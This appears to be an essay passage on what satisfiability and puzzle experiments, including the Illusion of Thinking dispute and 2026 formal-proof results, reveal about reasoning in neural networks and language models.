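Maniparambil and colleagues used a classifier to label the steps in the model's reasoning and look for better checking. On the hard mathematics problems, imitation raised the number of checks per answer from 0.1 to 4.0. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised it to 5.6 but cut backtracking by 80%. The version with the bonus restored backtracking and solved more problems with shorter runs of calculation and checking, so longer runs alone do not explain success. Backtracking does not explain most of the additional successes either. Of 24 correct answers to problems that only this version solved, three contained the patterns the researchers searched for, in which the model tries an approach and abandons it.

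Liu and colleagues also report more self-checking after SAT training, but their evidence is mainly selected examples. A stronger test would compare the original and trained models at the same answer length. If the trained model's advantage disappeared, longer reasoning would be a likely explanation for it.

Evidence that a model had learned a new procedure would have to come from its steps, such as correct unit propagation and systematic backtracking on unfamiliar formulas. The model trained in SATQuest could have succeeded on larger formulas by using such a procedure, or by trying assignments and checking them more carefully. Its weak transfer to the DIMACS format suggests that what it learned remained closely tied to the notation it had practised in.

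## What success or failure on a toy problem shows

A conventional solver can determine in a fraction of a second whether a formula with 50 variables is satisfiable, so nobody needs a neural network to do it. Results on such formulas matter if they support conclusions about other problems, other models or reasoning in general. People commonly draw four such conclusions, and each depends on a premise that satisfiability experiments alone cannot establish.

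### From satisfiability to other search problems

The first inference starts from NP-completeness:

1. A polynomial-time program can translate any problem in NP into SAT.
2. A model that is good at SAT can therefore solve the translated problems.
3. So skill at SAT carries over to scheduling, graph colouring and other search problems.

The first premise is a theorem. The second holds for a procedure that solves every formula, but researchers test a model on formulas of limited size from a particular generator. Translating other problems into satisfiability rarely produces formulas like those.

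Translating a problem into SAT can change it a lot, as a 9-by-9 Sudoku shows. The usual translation has a variable for each combination of cell and digit, which makes 729. It uses 81 clauses to require a digit in every cell and 8,748 to prevent any digit from occurring twice in a row, column or box. Many people solve these puzzles for fun, yet the formula has about 15 times as many variables as the 3-SAT formulas on which GPT-5 rarely finished. It is also unusual in having about 12 clauses per variable, nearly all with two literals. A random formula with those statistics would almost certainly be unsatisfiable, but the formula for a proper Sudoku always has a solution.

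NP-completeness also concerns only the worst case. Solvers that handle industrial formulas with millions of variables can fail on random 3-SAT formulas near the threshold with fewer than a thousand variables. For graph networks, industrial formulas can be the harder ones. Peltonen and Wattenhofer found that message passing could distinguish enough literals in nearly all random formulas but in only about half of those from the SAT Competition. Success or failure on random formulas is therefore weak evidence of how a method will do on real-world ones. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their random formulas may not represent real-world encodings, but they expect the results to transfer because of the theory of NP reductions. That theory guarantees that problems can be translated correctly into one another, but the translated problem may still be easier or harder for a language model.

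Translating problems into SAT works very well in engineering because solvers are reliable on the formulas those translations produce. Anyone who makes the same argument for a language model has to test the model on those formulas.

### SAT scores as an upper bound

Zhang and colleagues also make the more careful claim that a model's performance on SAT is a "conservative upper bound" on its performance on many other constraint problems. They consider a system that translates a problem into SAT, decides whether the formula is satisfiable, and converts the result into an answer. If the translation is faithful, a wrong decision about the formula gives a wrong answer. A system that decides 70% of its formulas correctly can therefore answer at most 70% of the original problems correctly.

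This is right for a system that works that way, provided that the 70% refers to the formulas it produces and not to random 3-SAT. But a model can solve the original problem by another method. For example, counting immediately shows that 11 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only 10 holes. The standard translation of this problem into a Boolean formula has 110 variables and 561 clauses, and proofs that work by combining clauses grow exponentially with the number of pigeons. A model that counts could therefore answer every question of this kind correctly even if it failed on all the corresponding formulas.

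Zhang and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, arguing that a model must reason about the underlying constraints to generalise, so it will increasingly resemble the three-step system. However, counting pigeons is also reasoning about the constraints, and it generalises to any number of pigeons.

Their experiments cannot settle whether the bound holds, because they translated problems in the opposite direction, from 3-SAT into vertex cover and packing. GPT-5 did worse on the resulting graphs than on the formulas, as the bound would predict, but these were large, artificial graphs built from random formulas. A better test would start with ordinary timetables or road networks and compare a model's direct answers with its answers to the SAT translations. If the direct answers were better, the bound would be wrong.

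Translating from SAT supports a narrower conclusion. A model that could solve every vertex cover problem with 320 nodes, and could translate 3-SAT formulas into such problems, could also solve every 3-SAT formula with 25 variables and 90 clauses. If it cannot solve those formulas, then it either fails on some graphs of that size or cannot translate reliably. Its failure does not show how common the difficult graphs are.

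### From success to reasoning

The second inference is that a network reasons because it correctly answers problems it has never seen. This assumes that only reasoning could produce those answers. BERT's scores on SimpleLogic are a counterexample, since they depended partly on the number of rules. The small 2-SAT transformer, by contrast, used something close to a correct method, but one that works only for five variables.

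A network can also succeed because a habit happens to fit the problem. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) had a language model make one move at a time and showed it the new position after each. As the number of disks grew, the model's choices differed more from the best moves, but also more from random ones. The researchers suggest that the model tended to repeat one pattern of moves at each size and succeeded when that pattern was right.

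In the Tower of Hanoi, the best first move takes the smallest disk to the target peg if the number of disks is odd and to the spare peg if it is even. A player who always started with the target peg would begin correctly with three, five or seven disks and wrongly with four, six or eight. Testing only one size could be misleading because it would not reveal this habit.

Human methods have limits too. A person who checks all 32 assignments of a five-variable formula has reasoned, even though they could not check a trillion. It is therefore fair to object to requiring a method that works at every size. Asking which method a network uses, and up to what size it works, is more useful than asking whether the network reasons.

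We can learn more about this from success far beyond the training sizes, especially when the set-up explains it. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) describes recurrent networks, which read a text in order and carry forward a memory of fixed size. The networks had to work through graphs of logical operations, and they could use a search command to list every place where a given symbol occurred in the text. They succeeded on graphs of 1,000 nodes, larger than those in training. Because they could search the text, they did not have to hold the whole graph in memory, and the same small steps could work at any size. Their success depended on the search tool as well as the network, just as the SAT networks' success depended on an external propagator.

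### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The third inference runs from failure on large problems to an absence of reasoning:

1. A model that had learned a procedure would apply it at any size.
2. The model solves small problems but fails on large ones.
3. So it has not learned the procedure and does not really reason.

This argument was at the centre of a public dispute in 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. All the models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Near that size they also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of space left (Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000 tokens per answer). Giving them the solution algorithm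 for the Tower of Hanoi did not help. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, answered within days, in a comment that Claude Opus mostly wrote. It made three main objections:

- **Output limits:** A complete list of moves becomes too long, and models sometimes stop on purpose. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.
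- **Unsolvable puzzles:** One of the puzzles asks how pairs of actors and agents can cross a river without any actor being left with someone else's agent. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, it has no solution, but the researchers had counted these cases as failures.
- **Programs:** When Lawsen asked for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, several models usually wrote a correct one. Lawsen ran only a few trials.

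The second objection was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable cases from a revised version. But the models had already begun to fail at three pairs, where a solution takes only 11 crossings. The first objection doesn't fully explain the failures. Lawsen's corrected estimate is about ten tokens per move, so a 12-disk solution needs roughly 41,000 tokens and fits within the limit. The models collapsed at around eight disks, and typically made their first wrong move at about move 40 of 255.

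Other experiments also suggest that answer length is not the only problem. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and each request started from the position it had reached. It still failed increasingly often from about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, and often got stuck in endless loops of legal moves, shifting disks back and forth. Su and colleagues likewise found that letting a model act step by step did not delay the collapse.

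On solvable river crossings, however, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini could handle 100 pairs with a boat for four. The solution takes 197 crossings, but they repeat a simple pattern in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back. Gemini had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where no such simple pattern works. The length of a solution was therefore a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty.

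### Small errors in long calculations

Small error rates add up over a long solution, as they did for the transformers trained on solver records. In Lawsen's example, a model that gets each token right 99.99% of the time has a less than 37% chance of producing a 10,000-token solution with no errors.

A constant chance of error at each move does not fully explain the Apple results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 31-move, five-disk puzzle almost every time. If it succeeded 98% of the time and errors were equally likely at every move, it should have completed the 255 moves for eight disks about 85% of the time. Its accuracy collapsed instead, which suggests that each move became less reliable as the number of disks grew. Random choice of tokens doesn't explain the collapse either. When Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable next token, it solved none of the eight-disk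 puzzles, compared with 18.2% under the usual randomness.

Organising the work differently can still remove the errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that a system of language-model calls solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. A single model without error correction would need to make fewer than one mistake in 1.5 million moves to have an even chance of solving it. The system split the task into single moves and chose each one by a vote among repeated calls. Language models could evidently supply the individual steps, even though they made mistakes when giving the whole solution in one long answer.

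Researchers can find out what goes wrong by separating different kinds of error. *LEAD* (2026) gives models the best strategy and has them write down both each move and the position it leads to, which distinguishes bad choices of move from mistakes in updating the position. The same distinction would be useful for SAT, because in a backtracking search a poor guess only makes the search longer, while a wrong deduction or a forgotten assignment can lead to a wrong answer. Most of the mistakes that Hazra and colleagues found in DeepSeek-R1's working were wrong deductions or forgotten assignments.

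People also fail at long calculations by hand. In 1873, William Shanks published π to 707 decimal places after years of work. A mistake made every digit after the 527th unreliable, and nobody found it until the 1940s. His mistake does not show that he could not reason, because a reasoner can know a procedure and still fail to complete it. The first premise of the inference is therefore too strong. But a careful person with a pencil and the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi would not usually go wrong at move 40. The 2025 models had a real weakness in following a known procedure, but this does not show that they could not reason.

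People use tools for such calculations, and models can too. A model with access to code can write a program for the Tower of Hanoi or pass a formula to a SAT solver. Shojaee and colleagues compare this to a student using software in an exam on integration by hand. Their objection is reasonable if the aim is to measure unaided execution, but not if the aim is to find out what a model can accomplish. They also note that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so Lawsen's models may have remembered the program instead of working it out. A puzzle with no published solution would be a better test of both unaided execution and tool use.

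The same caution applies to GPT-5's results on 50-variable formulas, since most of its runs timed out.

### From small networks to large language models

Researchers can examine every neuron of a small network, but a large language model may not solve the same problem in the same way. The fourth inference, that it does, assumes that networks of similar design learn similar methods. NeuroSAT and NeuroUNSAT are evidence against this assumption, since they had the same architecture but learned different methods from different data. Language models also learn from ordinary text and, unlike the small 2-SAT transformer, can write out intermediate steps.

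GPT-5 did well on 2-SAT formulas with 50 variables, but it cannot have used that transformer's truth-table method, which would have needed about 1.1 quadrillion neurons, one for each assignment.

A similar pattern of errors would be weak evidence that models share a method. Stronger evidence would be that models of increasing size all use it, or the result of an experiment inside a large model. For example, researchers could look for a stored list of the literals that follow from a guess, change one entry, and see whether the answer changes as the method predicts.

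Most of the existing evidence is of the weakest kind. Renaming the variables can cause errors in both small transformers and large language models. Madusanka and colleagues found similar weaknesses in three sizes of Flan-T5, but the largest had only 3 billion parameters. GPT-5, however, did not share BERT's weaknesses on problems like SimpleLogic. The SAT tests of large language models described above used the models' answers and written reasoning, not their internal activations. Shojaee and colleagues list their lack of access to internal activations as a limitation. Researchers could study the activations of models with public weights, such as GPT-OSS-120B.

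Some results carry over to larger networks without further experiments because they are theorems about a whole class of networks. For example, the limits on fixed-depth transformers that answer without writing out intermediate steps hold whether the network has a million parameters or a trillion, under the same assumptions about precision and complexity classes.

### Computer-checked proofs in 2026

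By late 2026, language models were doing mathematics far harder than any puzzle discussed here. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge directed the work towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances involving some mathematics that he had not mastered.

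The proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable Lean code, which Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains is too long for any person to check. The Lean community and the maintainers of its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it the next day. According to their joint statement, printed by the Chinese news site IT之家 in *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026), they compared the theorem with Mathlib's own statement of the Riemann Hypothesis and ran several independent proof checkers. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that two of these checkers have been formally proven unable to accept an incorrect proof.

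Like a witness for a SAT formula, a formal proof may be very hard to find, but a simple program can check it. A shortcut that predicts "true" or "false" cannot produce a proof, and Claude could not have memorised one that did not yet exist. The result is therefore much better evidence of reasoning than a high score on yes-or-no questions, though it does not show which methods Claude used to find the steps.

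Software verification is closer still to satisfiability. In October, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 entry points used for testing and inputs below 64 megabytes. They apply to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, and a separate program, Rocq, checked them. *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, from the Ukrainian news site РБК-Украина, describes some of the bugs Claude found in the process, including one in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory.

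A proof that no input crashes a program has the same form as a proof that no assignment satisfies a formula. Here it rules out more than 2^500,000,000 inputs, whereas a 50-variable formula has only 2^50 assignments. The software problem was not necessarily harder, because programmers write code for a purpose and a proof can use the code's structure. If a loop never lets a counter exceed the length of a list, that one fact covers every input. A random unsatisfiable formula near the threshold has no comparable pattern, so a model may have to work through many separate cases.

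Verification also needs a correct description of what the software should do. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, gives this as a major reason software is harder than mathematics, since designers cannot anticipate everything real users do. A system that translates problems into SAT has the same weakness in its first step, because even a perfect solver cannot make up for a formula that misstates the problem.

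### Comparing models from the same time

GPT-5's failures on 50-variable formulas were a poor guide to the mathematical ability of models at the time. GPT-5 came out in August 2025. The month before, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Models of that period could already write difficult proofs while having trouble with long formulas, so comparing GPT-5's failures with the later achievements described above does not show that models learned to reason within a year.

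Newer models also score higher on SATBench, which suggests that they have improved on satisfiability itself. But none of the studies described here tested the strongest models of late 2026 on random 3-SAT with 50 variables.

GPT-5 and Claude also worked under different conditions. GPT-5 had to solve its formulas without tools and within a time limit. Anthropic had Claude write a Lean version of the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the successful run took 11 days, after several earlier attempts. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that Claude's agents proved about 30,300 smaller theorems and used 29,500 of them. Because Lean rejects invalid proofs and the model can try again, unreliable attempts can produce a reliable result, as they did in the million-move Tower of Hanoi. Without such checking, even a 1% chance of error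 in each of the 29,500 proofs would almost certainly make the full proof wrong.

Testing a late-2026 model on the same matched pairs of 50-variable formulas would help separate these explanations. Researchers could test it first under the same conditions as GPT-5, then with more time, and finally with a program that checks each deduction but does not search. Success under the original conditions would mean that the models themselves had improved at this task. If the model needed the checker, similar checking probably contributed a good deal to its achievements in mathematics and software.
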